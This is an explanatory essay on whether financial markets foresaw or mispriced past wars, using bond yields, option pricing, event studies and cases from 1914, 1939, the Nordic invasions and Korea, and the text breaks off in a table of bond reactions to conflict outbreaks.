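# Did financial markets anticipate past invasions and wars, or misprice them?

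## What would it mean for a market to foresee a war?

War changes what financial assets are worth. A government at war borrows heavily and may stop paying its debts, companies lose customers and sometimes factories, and the price of oil jumps when fighting threatens the supply. Investors who sell in time avoid the loss, so they have a reason to try to predict wars. Economists and political scientists therefore treat old market prices as a record of what investors expected. They use the price of a country's bonds in the weeks before an invasion to estimate how likely investors thought the invasion was.

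Days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, The Economist gave the usual verdict that "investors are terrible at forecasting wars" (quoted in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, a 2023 study by Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera of how government bonds react to armed conflict). This verdict combines two claims. The first is that wars took investors by surprise, which a price chart can usually show. The second is that investors mispriced war, which is much harder to prove because it means that they misjudged the odds or the costs given what anyone could have known at the time, and that they erred in the same direction across many cases.

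### What each asset pays in a war

A government bond is a loan in which the buyer pays a price today and the government pays back fixed sums later. The yield is the buyer's annual return if every payment arrives, so it rises when the price falls. A bond that pays 100 in a year and costs 94 yields about 6.4%. If a similar bond from a safe borrower such as the US Treasury costs 97, it yields about 3.1%, and the gap of 3.3 percentage points is the sovereign spread. War hurts bondholders when the government misses payments or makes its creditors accept less (a "haircut"). It can also hurt them through inflation if the bond pays in the country's own currency.

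War does not always lead to default. *Disaster Risk through Investors' Eyes* (Margalef, 2024) uses a historical count in which 95 wars between states led to 45 defaults. This affects what we can infer about war from the price of a credit default swap (CDS), an insurance contract that pays only if the borrower defaults. The price is a yearly premium, and dividing it by the share that creditors would lose gives a rough chance of default. A premium of 3% a year on a bond that would lose 60% implies about a 5% chance of default a year. If only war could cause a default, and half of all wars did so, the chance of war would be about 10% a year.

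Shares are claims on future profits, so a war's effect on their price depends on the company and on how far away the war is. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, found that US airline and technology shares fell as an invasion grew more likely, while shares in gold miners and oil drillers rose. Yields on US government bonds fell, meaning their prices rose. A safe country's debt can gain from a war elsewhere. Currencies tend to weaken when people expect fighting at home and move their savings abroad. A central bank can hold the exchange rate up for a while, and the rate then carries little information about the risk of war.

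Oil futures fix a price today for oil to be delivered in a stated month. Comparing the prices of contracts for different months shows how long traders expect a disruption to last. Leigh and colleagues found that in the winter before the invasion of Iraq, prices for delivery within months moved strongly with the chance of war, while prices for delivery two years out hardly moved.

An option gives its owner the right to buy an asset (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price, the strike. When a share index stands at 900, a put with a strike of 600 pays off only after a crash, so its price is close to a price for disaster insurance. A combination of calls is more informative. A trader buys one call with a strike just below some level, sells two at that level and buys one just above it. The package pays only if the asset finishes near that level, so its price measures the weight investors give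 to that outcome. Repeating this for every level produces an option-implied distribution.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose that an asset will be worth V_peace if peace holds for the next few months and V_war if war comes. Let q be the chance of war, and ignore interest because the period is short. An investor who cares only about the average outcome will pay

P = (1 − q) · V_peace + q · V_war

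At any lower price, buying would bring a profit on average, and buyers would bid the price up. At any higher price, sellers would push it down. Solving for q gives

q = (V_peace − P) / (V_peace − V_war)

q is the discount already in the price divided by the full loss that war would bring. If an asset worth 100 in peace and 40 in war trades at 94, the discount is 6, the full loss is 60, and q is 6/60, or 10%.

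The price of 94 is public, but the wartime value of 40 is an estimate. If war would cut the asset's value only to 80, the same discount of 6 would imply a probability of war, q, of 30% (6/20) rather than 10% (6/60). An investor who thinks war is unlikely but ruinous and another who thinks it is fairly likely but mild can therefore agree that 94 is a fair price, and an outsider can't tell from the price alone which of them is typical.

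Published estimates depend substantially on the choice of V_war. Margalef assumes that a war between states leads to default half the time and that a default costs creditors 56%, for an average loss of 28%. Rexer and colleagues note that Ukraine's bonds fell to 22 cents on the dollar in the month after the invasion, a loss of 78% from face value. If the peace value is 100, a discount of 6 implies a 21% chance of war with a 28% loss, and about an 8% chance with a 78% loss.

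Rexer and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied bond prices after conflicts began. Bonds fell less than their model predicts for investors with accurate beliefs. Investors may have already put the chance of conflict at about 35%, when the historical frequency was 14%, so the outbreak was less of a shock to them. Or they may have had the frequency right but thought that a year of conflict would cost them about 4.4% of a bond's payments, when 5.8% was nearer the truth. A range of other combinations of these two errors fits equally well. Rexer and colleagues find a small error about cost more plausible than a large one about probability, but they concede that they cannot separate the two using a single price effect.

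In principle, option prices can show whether investors expect war to take the asset to 40 or to 80. A contract that pays 1 if the asset ends below 60 should cost 0.10 in the first case and nothing in the second. An event contract, which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a stated date, avoids the problem because its payoff is known in advance. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) consider such contracts a valuable benchmark for expectations about the economy. Neither instrument traded in useful volume for most past wars, so the honest approach there is to try a low and a high figure for the loss given war and report a range for q.

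V_war is also an average over short wars, long wars and wars that spread. If investors are already 95% sure of war, the asset in the example trades at 43, and almost the only news left is what kind of war it will be. If the first days suggest a short war that would leave the asset worth 60, the price rises at the outbreak. Leigh and colleagues used this reasoning before the Iraq invasion to explain why US shares would probably rally once an expected war began.

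### Why a crash proves surprise and not mispricing

If war breaks out when the asset is priced at 94, the price falls to 40, a loss of 57%. A fall that large can happen even if investors' 10% estimate was exactly right, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes occur. Had investors put the chance of war at 50%, the asset would have been priced at 70 and would still have lost 30 points. The loss approaches zero only as q approaches 100%.

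This is where a common inference goes wrong. Margalef argues that if investors had accurately anticipated a war there would be no strong reaction at its start, because prices would already contain the risk. That holds only if accurate anticipation means near-certainty, and on the evidence available beforehand the accurate figure may have been 30%. A strong reaction does show that investors were not close to sure. It does not even rule out anticipation, since the price may already have moved part of the way, as it has in the even-chance case, from 100 to 70. (Margalef also estimates the probability of war directly, day by day, and finds it low before the 2022 invasion. That is better evidence, though it rests on the assumed losses.)

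Rexer and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study by Thomas Chadefaux, which took the jump in bond yields after historical wars broke out as a sign that investors had underestimated the risk. In their model, bond prices fall when a conflict begins whenever it is costly and investors were not already certain it would happen, even if investors had estimated the risk well.

A calm market is just as easy to misread. In February 2022, after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine and before the full-scale invasion, an article in The Conversation noted that US and European share indices had barely moved. It suggested that investors had already priced in the risk of at least a minor conflict, and that they might also expect little damage to Western profits. Either would keep prices steady, but so would investors giving the news too little weight.

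Proving mispricing requires data on many crises, including those that ended peacefully. If q is correctly 10%, then in nine crises out of ten the asset recovers from 94 to 100 and its buyer gains 6. In the tenth the buyer loses 54, which cancels the nine gains. If war instead followed three crises out of ten, buyers would gain 6 seven times and lose 54 three times, an average loss of 12 per crisis, and anyone who regularly bet on war would have profited. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases by studying only the crises that led to war, because buyers lose 54 in each of those crises either way.

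A handful of crises is also too few to test whether a market's odds were right. If each crisis has a 10% chance of leading to war, twenty independent crises will produce four or more wars about 13% of the time, although the expected number is two. It takes about a hundred crises before a doubled rate is hard to attribute to luck, because twenty or more wars would then occur by chance only about once in 500 samples. Researchers can also make the opposite error if a catastrophe never occurs in the years they study, because insurance against it will look too expensive even if the price was fair. Economists call this a "peso problem", and Leigh and colleagues mention it as one explanation for the high price of puts that pay only in a crash.

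### What investors believe and what prices imply

The investor in the example cares only about averages. Real people value an extra dollar more when they are poor, which raises the price of anything that pays in bad times. *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2016) defines the risk-neutral probability of an outcome as today's price of one unit of money payable only if that outcome occurs, divided by the sum of such prices over all possible outcomes. The q in the formula above is a risk-neutral probability, so for a damaging war it will be higher than the probability investors actually assign.

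How much higher depends on two numbers. The first is risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. Margalef uses 4, a figure from the economist Robert Barro's work on rare disasters. The second is how much poorer the war would make investors. If it cuts their consumption by 20%, an extra dollar in wartime is worth 0.8 to the power of −4, or 2.44 times as much as in peace. Let investors believe in a 10% chance of war. War then gets a weight of 0.10 × 2.44 = 0.244 and peace keeps its weight of 0.90, so

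q = 0.244 / (0.244 + 0.90) = 21%

In the earlier example, where the asset traded at 94, reversing the same calculation converts the 10% into a believed chance of only about 4%.

| Fall in investors' consumption if war comes | Value of an extra dollar, relative to peace | What a believed 10% looks like in prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.44 | 21% |
| 29% | 3.94 | 30% |

The top row uses Margalef's estimate of how much a war between states lowers consumption growth, and the bottom row uses the size of Barro's general economic disaster.

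The correction depends on how much a war would change the consumption of the people who hold the asset. A New York fund may own bonds of a country close to a border war, but that war would barely affect its clients' consumption, so the correction is almost zero. A war between great powers would make nearly all investors poorer at once, so nobody could insure against it cheaply, and the gap between the odds implied by prices and the odds investors believe would be wide.

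For a war that hurts investors, correcting for risk aversion always lowers the probability implied by prices. If raw prices implied a 5% chance on the eve of such a war, investors believed the chance was even lower. If prices implied more wars than occurred, the excess could reflect the war-risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, rather than an error. The size of the correction is partly guesswork. Leigh and colleagues tried risk-aversion values of 0, 1 and 2, all well below Margalef's 4. Depending on this choice alone, their estimate of the chance that war would make US shares fall more than 20% ranged between roughly 10% and 20%.

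### How an event study works

An event study compares an asset's return around a dated event with the return a researcher would have expected without it. In finance, researchers usually estimate the expected return from the asset's past relation to the wider market. Rexer and colleagues instead use a comparison group of countries that had no conflict in the whole period. They compare the affected country's bonds with that group's over the 30 days on either side of a conflict's first violent incident (or of a serious new outbreak after a long lull). If the affected country's bonds were already doing worse than the others before onset, investors had probably expected trouble.

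Turning the price change into the full effect of the event takes one more step. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, write it as

full effect = price change / (1 − prior probability)

which is the two-state formula in another form: a fall of 54 divided by 0.9 gives the full loss of 60. A researcher who assumes that a war came out of nowhere, when investors had given it even odds, will find only half of the true effect.

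The method is fragile, as Snowberg and colleagues show with the 2004 US presidential election. They combined nine reasonable time windows with three possible prior probabilities of a victory for George W. Bush. The 27 resulting estimates of how his win affected US shares ranged from −7.5% to +12.8%. When they used a prediction market to track his chances through the night, they estimated the effect at 2.1%, which only one of the 27 estimates matched.

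The most obvious problem is that other news can distort the result. The same authors point out that an event study would have attributed a fall in share prices of over 2% to the Democrats' capture of the House of Representatives in the 2006 elections. If the window had been extended to include the resignation of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, the study would have shown a rise of more than 2%. Oil prices in the winter of 2002–03 reflected turmoil in Venezuela as well as the approach of war in Iraq, so Leigh and colleagues used the yield on bonds of Venezuela's state oil company to filter out the effect of the turmoil.

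Sanctions are a subtler difficulty because they tend to come with the war. When an attacker's shares collapse, part of the loss comes from the fighting and part from the expected sanctions. A shareholder can count both as loss given war, but the split matters a good deal for recovering q because governments can impose sanctions without a war, and can also threaten them and then hold back.

Bonds and shares also fall when central banks raise interest rates, even in countries that nobody is threatening. Using the sovereign spread instead of the yield removes much of this effect, but not all of it, because higher rates hurt weak borrowers more than strong ones. Rexer and colleagues account for this by letting the affected countries' bonds respond in their own way to US shares, market volatility, an index of emerging-market bonds and commodity prices.

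### Lead time, size of the signal and false alarms

Three tests help compare one war with another. The first is lead time, the interval between the first warning in prices and the start of the war. To measure it fairly, analysts need to decide in advance what counts as a warning, because otherwise they can always find some dip on the chart and call it one. For example, they could require a country's spread to be wider than on 95% of days in the past year and to have widened against its neighbours' spreads.

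A signal can come months before a war and still be very small. Its size is the change in q, calculated using both a low and a high estimate of the loss given war. In the running example, a fall from 100 to 94 means that investors came to put the chance of war at between 10% and 30%, before any correction for risk aversion. It is natural to compare that range with what well-informed people outside the market thought at the time.

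Counting false alarms requires applying the same rule to periods when no war followed. Imagine 1,000 months of data from many countries, ten of which came just before a war. Suppose the rule gives a warning in eight of those ten months and in 5% of the other 990, or about 50. War then follows only eight of about 58 warnings, or 14%. Investors can't avoid all false alarms unless they wait until war is certain. Prices were right if q was about 14% in the months with warnings.

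## Did investors see the two world wars coming?

Bond prices in London, then the world's largest capital market, hardly reflected the approach of the First World War until late July 1914, though histories tend to present the earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans as leading up to it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, collected the weekly yields that The Economist printed that June and July. British consols, government bonds with no repayment date, yielded 3.38% on 5 June and 3.33% on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum. The yield jumped only in the following week, to 3.55%.

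| Yield, % a year | 5 June | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.38 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.49 | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, so the column for 26 June gives the last yields before the crisis. Four weeks later, the yield on consols was unchanged. French yields rose slightly, but half of the rise came before the assassination, so that half must have had another cause.

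Austrian bonds moved earlier. Their yield rose from 4.65% on 10 July to 4.94% on 17 July, six days before the ultimatum. For a bond that pays 4 a year, that is a fall in price from about 86 to 81. By 24 July the price was 80, 7% lower than on 10 July. Converting this fall into a probability of war requires an estimate of how much bonds would lose if war came. Ferguson's *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (2005) quotes the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch, who predicted in 1899 that a war would cut the price of securities by 25 to 50%. If investors expected losses of that size, the price on 24 July implied a 14–28% chance of war. (A short campaign against Serbia alone would have cost bondholders less, so the implied chance of any war at all was higher.) The same calculation for consols gives 2–4%.

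Investors had many warnings about the cost of a war, but they thought war itself was unlikely. The Economist had written as early as 1885 that war could mean "little else than bankruptcy" for Russia.

### The exchanges close

Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July 1914, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. By 30 July all the other continental exchanges had shut, and London and New York followed on the 31st. It was the London exchange's first such closure since its founding in 1773, and it lasted until 4 January 1915. New York resumed limited trading in bonds in late November 1914 and lifted its last restrictions in April 1915.

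The exchange produced no ordinary prices for the first five months of Britain's war, which began on 4 August. This gap is serious because both the two-state formula and the event study need a price from after the outbreak. Dealers kept trading bonds in the street. From scattered quotations in The Times, Ferguson calculates that by the end of 1914 Russian bonds were down 8.8%, consols 9.3%, French bonds 13.2% and Austrian bonds 23%.

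Those figures probably understate how far prices would have fallen without government help. The British government let debtors postpone their payments, and the Treasury promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on commercial bills, so fewer holders had to sell for whatever they could get. Ferguson thinks that in open markets prices might have collapsed as they did in 1929. Many financiers also still expected a short war. By 1920 an investor who had held on to British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation, and the Bolsheviks had defaulted on Russia's debt altogether. Investors learned of these losses over years, and prices from the summer of 1914 don't reflect them.

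The last prices before the closures are also hard to interpret. Stock dealers had borrowed heavily to hold their shares, and when prices slipped, banks called in loans and forced more sales. Law & Liberty's *The Financial Panic of 1914*, a review of Richard Roberts's history of the episode, describes a market breakdown that threatened the financial system more than the crisis of 2007–08 did. The scramble for cash also distorted the exchange rate. Between 23 July and 4 August the pound rose from $4.88 to $6.25 as Europeans sold American assets to bring their money home, although the United States was neutral and far from the armies. Some of the jump in consol yields in the final week must likewise reflect a need for cash rather than a new estimate of the odds of war.

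### Why London had grown calm

Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, compared London bond prices with commentary in the financial press and found that political events moved the market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Before 1880, the prices of Austrian, French, German and Russian bonds often swung sharply on political news. The Moroccan and Balkan crises of the decade before 1914 barely moved them.

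Ferguson considers several explanations. Governments that joined the gold standard promised to pay in money of fixed value, which removed one of the ways a war could hurt bondholders. Greater financial integration brought more capital into each market, and changes in the great powers' budgets may have made default look less likely. He prefers the explanation that national bond markets had grown more separate. Presumably, if a country's own citizens held more of its debt, there were fewer nervous foreigners in London to sell it. But he concludes that even this cannot explain why investors in London were so slow to see the danger in 1914.

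Another possibility is that markets were calm because the world was. Consol returns became less than half as volatile between 1815 and the First World War. Brown, Burdekin and Weidenmier (2005), in *Volatility in an Era of Reduced Uncertainty*, found that neither news events nor economic data explain the decline, and they credit the period's political stability. This fits with what happened to smaller borrowers. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, cite an estimate that news of war raised the yields of emerging-market bonds in London by an average of 3 percentage points in 1870–1914, nearly doubling them. London investors still reacted to wars, but they had stopped expecting one between the great powers.

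Investors in Brussels were more nervous. Verdickt (2020), in *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior*, compared the amount of newspaper coverage of war before 1914 with the behaviour of companies and investors on the Brussels stock exchange. When coverage of war increased, share prices fell, managers cut dividends, apparently to build up reserves, and companies postponed selling shares to the public. Prices tended to recover when war was only threatened, but kept drifting down after wars began. The recoveries could mean that investors had overreacted, or that they had fairly priced a danger which then passed. The continued decline is harder to reconcile with fair pricing, since it suggests that investors were slow to grasp what a war would cost even after it had started.

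In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) ask whether falling bond prices signalled that investors expected the wars of the early twentieth century. They conclude that investors began to anticipate major wars because regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans had created uncertainty. This qualifies Ferguson's account but need not contradict it, because the bonds of a country near a Balkan war can fall simply because that war is expensive. Evidence that investors feared a general war would have to come from the bonds of countries that had no part in the fighting, and Ferguson found the prices of these bonds steady in London until the last week of July 1914.

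### Was the London price wrong?

Investors' calm in early July 1914 may have been reasonable. The great powers had come through repeated crises without fighting each other, and Jopp (2021), in *War, Bond Prices, and Public Opinion*, notes that many people may have expected the assassination to cause only another localised Balkan conflict. For a world war to follow, Austria-Hungary had to attack Serbia, Russia had to step in, and Germany, France and Britain had to join. If each of those three steps had an even chance given the one before, the chance of the whole sequence was one in eight. But only three steps were needed, and all of them happened within about a week.

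Ferguson argues that the war can't have been highly probable beforehand, or more people would have seen it coming. He also says that nobody could have put a number on the probability, and quotes John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 listed "the prospect of a European war" among the things about which "we simply do not know". This position is reasonable, but it uses the surprise of well-informed investors as evidence that the true odds were low, so one can't also use that surprise to show that they misjudged the odds.

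The 24 July price is the most open to criticism, because consols still implied only a 2–4% chance of war after the ultimatum had been issued. Weekly figures can't show whether even that price was wrong. At the conference where Ferguson presented his paper, the economist Edward Glaeser asked for detailed prices from 25 June to 1 August, which would show whether investors responded to each step of the escalation as it came. London investors anticipated the war by about a week, or two weeks if they held Austrian bonds. One crisis is not enough to establish whether they also mispriced the risk.

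### What investors learned for 1939

Many of the people running London's banks in the 1930s had lived through 1914, and Ferguson argues that they had learned from it. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. French bonds started to slide in 1935, and Czech bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1938. Gold and dollars were leaving the Bank of England more than a year and a half before the war. The Munich agreement of September 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia in exchange for peace, only briefly interrupted the outflow. That October The Economist wrote that few people in the City had failed to envisage "the strong possibility of an armed conflict". Ferguson suggests that investors had priced in the war at least one year, and perhaps as many as three years, before it began.

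Crediting investors with three years' foresight is generous. They had plenty of other reasons to sell foreign bonds in the 1930s, as Ferguson acknowledges, since governments were defaulting and restricting payments abroad because of the Depression. Shares in the arms maker Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936, but rearmament would have enriched the company even without a war. And if British investors were moving their wealth to safety in America, Britain's net assets there should have grown, but they shrank by over $600 million between 1936 and 1938.

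The economist Hélène Rey illustrated the underlying problem in a comment printed with Ferguson's paper, by applying his kind of warning signs to the spring of 2008. In five years the futures price of copper had risen by 413% and that of gold by 183%, the dollar was falling and the financial system was under stress. Interpreted in the same way as the prices of 1938, these signs would have pointed to a coming world war, but China's growth and the American housing crash were far more likely causes.

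Investors who did foresee the war often drew the wrong conclusion about what to buy. American shares looked safer than British ones, both from the experience of 1914–18 and because German bombers could reach London but not New York. Yet between September 1939 and May 1945 British shares rose by 63%, while American shares gained only 6% in sterling. Barry Eichengreen, another commentator on the paper, pointed out that this is what should happen when investors expect a war. British share prices had already fallen in anticipation, so they had less far to fall once it began. American investors may have underestimated the chance that the United States would join the war.

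### German and Austrian bonds in Zurich

A stricter test is to find the dates when prices shifted abruptly using a statistical procedure, and only then compare them with historical events, because a six-year decline in prices can fit many explanations. Frey and Kucher (1999) did this in *Wars and Markets* with German and Austrian government bonds traded in Zurich. Switzerland was neutral and put few limits on trading. The bonds also paid in Swiss francs, so inflation in Germany could not by itself reduce the payments.

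Their equation for the price of a country's bonds in month t is

ln p(t) = a + b · ln p(t−1) + c · ln m(t) + g · D(t) + noise

Here p is an index of that country's bonds and m is an index of all government bonds in Zurich. Including m filters out movements that affected every borrower. D is 0 before a candidate date and 1 from that date on, so g measures the sudden shift. Frey and Kucher first slid a 36-month window along the data from 1933 to 1948 to find periods that probably contained a break. Within each period, they tested each possible month and kept the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a break.

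For Germany they found that bonds fell 17% in March 1939, when German troops occupied what remained of the Czech lands, and 38.7% in September, when Germany invaded Poland. A bond worth 100 before March would have fallen to 83 and then to 51. If 51 was its value in war, the March fall of 17 was about a third of the full loss of 49, which implies that investors saw roughly a one-in-three chance of war nearly six months ahead. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because German bonds had been falling since the middle of 1938 and the starting value of 100 already reflected some fear of war. Still, investors were far from certain, since the bonds lost more than a third of their remaining value when war broke out.

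Austria's bondholders had less warning. Their bonds gained value between 1933 and 1937, began to fall at the start of 1938, and lost 45.7% in March, when Germany annexed the country. Germany formally took over the debt but subjected payments to its strict currency controls.

The method is weakest when the researcher looks for an event to explain each break the statistics find. Frey and Kucher's procedure also found a 7.9% rise in German bonds in July 1936, which they attribute to the Berlin Olympics. They may be right, but almost every month of the late 1930s had a headline that could explain a rise or a fall, so a match between a break and an event is weaker evidence than it looks.

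### The Nordic countries, one by one

Daniel Waldenström and Bruno Frey used a similar approach for Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in 1938–40. They assumed that a bond's yield fluctuates around a constant average until some date, then around a new one. They estimated the number, timing and size of these shifts, requiring a minimum gap between them. The bonds of all four countries traded in Stockholm, so prices there give an outside view of Denmark, Finland and Norway. This study is more useful than the others because the four countries met different fates. The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940, and Sweden stayed out of the war.

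In Stockholm, Finnish yields rose by 8.6 percentage points around the start of September 1939, just after the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union and almost three months before the Soviet attack. Finland's own leaders were less worried, and in mid-November they began sending home troops they had mobilised in October. Danish yields in Stockholm rose by 1.4 points in late August and by 2.2 in December, and Norwegian yields by 2.0 points in September and 1.8 in December. Historians of Denmark and Norway generally describe the German invasions as a complete surprise. Waldenström and Frey conclude that investors had seen more danger than the histories suggest, although yields jumped again when the troops arrived, so investors had not been certain of an invasion.

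They also estimate the probability investors gave to war just before each attack: 40% for Denmark, 35% for Finland and 54% for Norway. They divide the yield just before the attack by the peak just after it. The yield on Danish bonds, for example, rose from about 7.5% to 19%. This method is crude because even a perfectly safe country pays some yield, so it would get a positive probability of war. Subtracting a peacetime yield of 4% from both numbers lowers the estimates to 23%, 25% and 33%. But the two-state formula uses prices rather than yields. For ten-year bonds with a 4% coupon, converting yields to prices first gives about 37% for Denmark, 50% for Finland and 43% for Norway. The published figures are therefore reasonable in size, partly by luck, but the ranking of the three countries depends on the method.

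Norwegian bonds showed much weaker signs of alarm in their home market. Yields in Oslo rose by a total of 1.3 percentage points between September 1939 and January 1940, then fell by 0.55 points in mid-March, when Finland and the Soviet Union made peace. Germany invaded Norway less than four weeks later. Investors in Oslo had lowered their estimate of the danger just before the invasion, a mistake that investors in Stockholm did not make with Norwegian bonds. Local investors may have known less, or they may have had less to lose, because governments in trouble tend to treat foreign creditors worse than their own citizens.

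Sweden is the closest thing in these data to a false alarm. Its yields in Stockholm rose by 0.66 points in September and 0.44 in December, more than the net rise in Norwegian yields in Oslo by late March. Someone comparing the two home markets on the eve of the invasion could not have told which country Germany was going to attack. Investors may still have priced Sweden's risk correctly, since the country may have been lucky to escape invasion. The four neighbours also faced the same war, so their yields are closer to one observation than to four.

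### Korea, and how long investors remember

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, a third world war was a serious possibility. China entered the war in October, General Douglas MacArthur pressed President Truman to allow atomic attacks, and a Soviet response in Europe was conceivable. The Soviet Union had at most five usable atomic bombs and the United States had 369, so people could still imagine a long conventional war like the Second World War.

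The Dow Jones index fell overnight from 224 to 214, then recovered slightly. London dealers marked prices down as a precaution. Copper, rubber, tin and the shares of companies that produced such materials rose by more than other shares fell, because investors remembered that the Second World War had raised prices permanently. China's entry into the war and Truman's dismissal of MacArthur barely affected markets.

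If a 4.5% fall in the Dow entirely reflected fear of a world war that would cut share prices by 25–50%, it would imply a 9–18% chance of such a war. But some of the fall surely reflected the Korean war itself, and the taxes and controls that would come with it. US shares did well in the following years, as one would expect when a feared disaster doesn't happen, so their gains don't show whether prices in 1950 reflected the risk fairly or exaggerated it.

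Ferguson tentatively concludes from these episodes that a world war stops affecting investors' behaviour after about 25 years. He links this to the length of a career in finance, which averaged just under 25.5 years for the heads of five large American banks in 2008. The idea fits 1914, when no living banker had worked through a war on the scale of Napoleon's, as well as the late 1930s and the Korean War, when memories of a world war were fresh.

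The timing fits other cases less well. London's bond market became less sensitive to politics from about 1881, only ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, when bankers still had every reason to remember how a war between great powers affected bonds. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, just 17 years after the Second World War, yet the Dow fell by only about 2% on each of two days. Ferguson explains this differently, arguing that a war with hydrogen bombs was so far beyond calculation that hedging against it was pointless. Rey was unconvinced, because people who truly expected the world to end would presumably spend their savings.

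Investors can also grow calmer without forgetting past wars. Suppose that investors in 1871 can't tell whether the chance of a great-power war starting is 4% a year or 1%, and consider both equally likely. Their estimate for the next year is 2.5%. After 43 years of peace, anyone who remembers everything and follows the rules of probability will have cut that estimate to 1.6%, because a long peace is evidence that wars are rare. Investors who forget and investors who learn both become calmer, and it would take many more wars than these to tell them apart. William Nordhaus made the same complaint at the conference, saying that Ferguson's choice of the world wars tested whether markets had predicted the outliers, and that it would be better to examine a century of wars, border incidents and rumours of war.

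## What do studies of hundreds of wars show?

The study that Nordhaus asked for would cover wars, border incidents and rumours of war. Researchers have since examined all three, mostly in separate studies, and their conclusions about investors depend heavily on which events they included. Researchers who looked only at wars found that the outbreak surprised investors, while those who also looked at threats found that prices often move before a war starts, and also move on threats that pass without one.

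Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields to estimate how much risk of war investors saw at the time, covering all conflicts between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and to react with surprise as soon as it began. Wars involving democracies shocked markets more, and investors did not get better at forecasting wars over the period.

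The jumps in yields did not shrink over time, even though investors got news much faster. A banker in 1830 could wait weeks for news from a distant capital, while one in 2000 had satellite pictures and live television. This is some evidence that slow news was not the reason wars surprised investors. It is not conclusive, because a jump in yields depends both on how unlikely investors thought the war was and on how much it will cost them, so costlier wars could have offset better forecasts. The result for democracies is ambiguous for the same reason. Investors may have thought democracies unlikely to fight, or the wars that democracies fought, which include both world wars, may have been more expensive.

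### How a good forecaster looks in a sample of wars

Suppose that investors face 1,000 tense situations and correctly estimate the chance of war in each. The chance is 40% in 100 of them and 4% in the other 900. About 40 wars will come from the first group and 36 from the second, so the investors' average estimate before these 76 wars will be 23%. A historian who studies only the 76 wars will accurately report that investors gave war less than one chance in four on average and were almost completely calm before nearly half of the outbreaks, even though the investors made no mistake.

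A sample that contains only wars leaves out the 924 situations that ended peacefully, which would provide the evidence that investors did not misprice the risk. In 60 of those situations, investors put the chance of war at 40% and no war followed.

Comparing such a sample with ordinary times can still show whether investors can tell dangerous situations from safe ones. If yields just before wars looked the same as at any other time, investors would have had no idea where the next war was coming from, even if they had the overall frequency right. Investors' average estimate was 7.6% across all 1,000 situations and three times as high before wars. The comparison can't show whether 23% was too low.

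### Forecasts that change the outcome

Chadefaux suggests that wars may surprise even sensible investors, because predicting a war can make it less likely. When people expect a war, governments have a reason to negotiate, arm or back down. The wars that still happen are then disproportionately ones that nobody predicted.

Clever investors would allow for the effect of bond prices on the risk of war. Suppose that war has a 60% chance if bond prices imply no risk, and that each percentage point of risk they do imply makes the two governments careful enough to remove one point of actual risk. If prices imply a 60% chance, the true chance is zero and bonds are a bargain. If prices imply no risk, the true chance is 60% and investors should sell. Prices are accurate only if they imply a 30% chance, because the governments' caution then lowers the true chance to 30%, though a historian who knows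 how dangerous the dispute was at the start may think those prices complacent.

This can work even if ministers don't follow bond prices, because the same warnings usually reach investors and diplomats. Nervous lenders could also make an attack more likely if they charge a weak government so much to borrow that it can't afford its defence.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke goes further and argues that the onset of war is inherently unpredictable. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of prices on the prediction market Polymarket, cites his argument alongside Chadefaux's result. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and good reasons to bluff. If outsiders could tell who was bluffing, the opponent probably could too, and the two sides could settle on terms that reflected the likely result of a war. On this view, wars come from the disputes that were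 hardest to predict, so steady bond prices beforehand are not evidence of an error. The argument is strongest for the exact date of a war. It is less convincing as an explanation of why investors would fail to notice that a region had become more dangerous.

### Outbreaks of fighting, day by day

Rexer and colleagues responded to Chadefaux using daily prices and an explicit model of what investors should do. They matched 313 outbreaks of fighting in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020 with the prices of foreign-currency government bonds. The outbreaks came from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records individual violent incidents.

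Their headline result is that bonds with a face value of 100 had fallen by 1.2 points after 15 days. It comes from only the 91 outbreaks in which government forces took part. All 313 outbreaks together had no measurable effect.

| Outbreak | Average change in bond price over the next 30 days, in points |
|---|---|
| All 313 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Government forces involved (91) | −0.7 |
| Between armed groups, without the government (159) | +0.1 (not significant) |
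| Violence against civilians (63) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| **Within the 91 that involved government forces:** | |
| Less than 25 miles from the capital | −2.0 |
| Farther from the capital | −0.5 |
| Deadliest fifth | −2.5 |
| Rebels want to take over the state | −2.0 |
| Rebels want a region | −0.5 |

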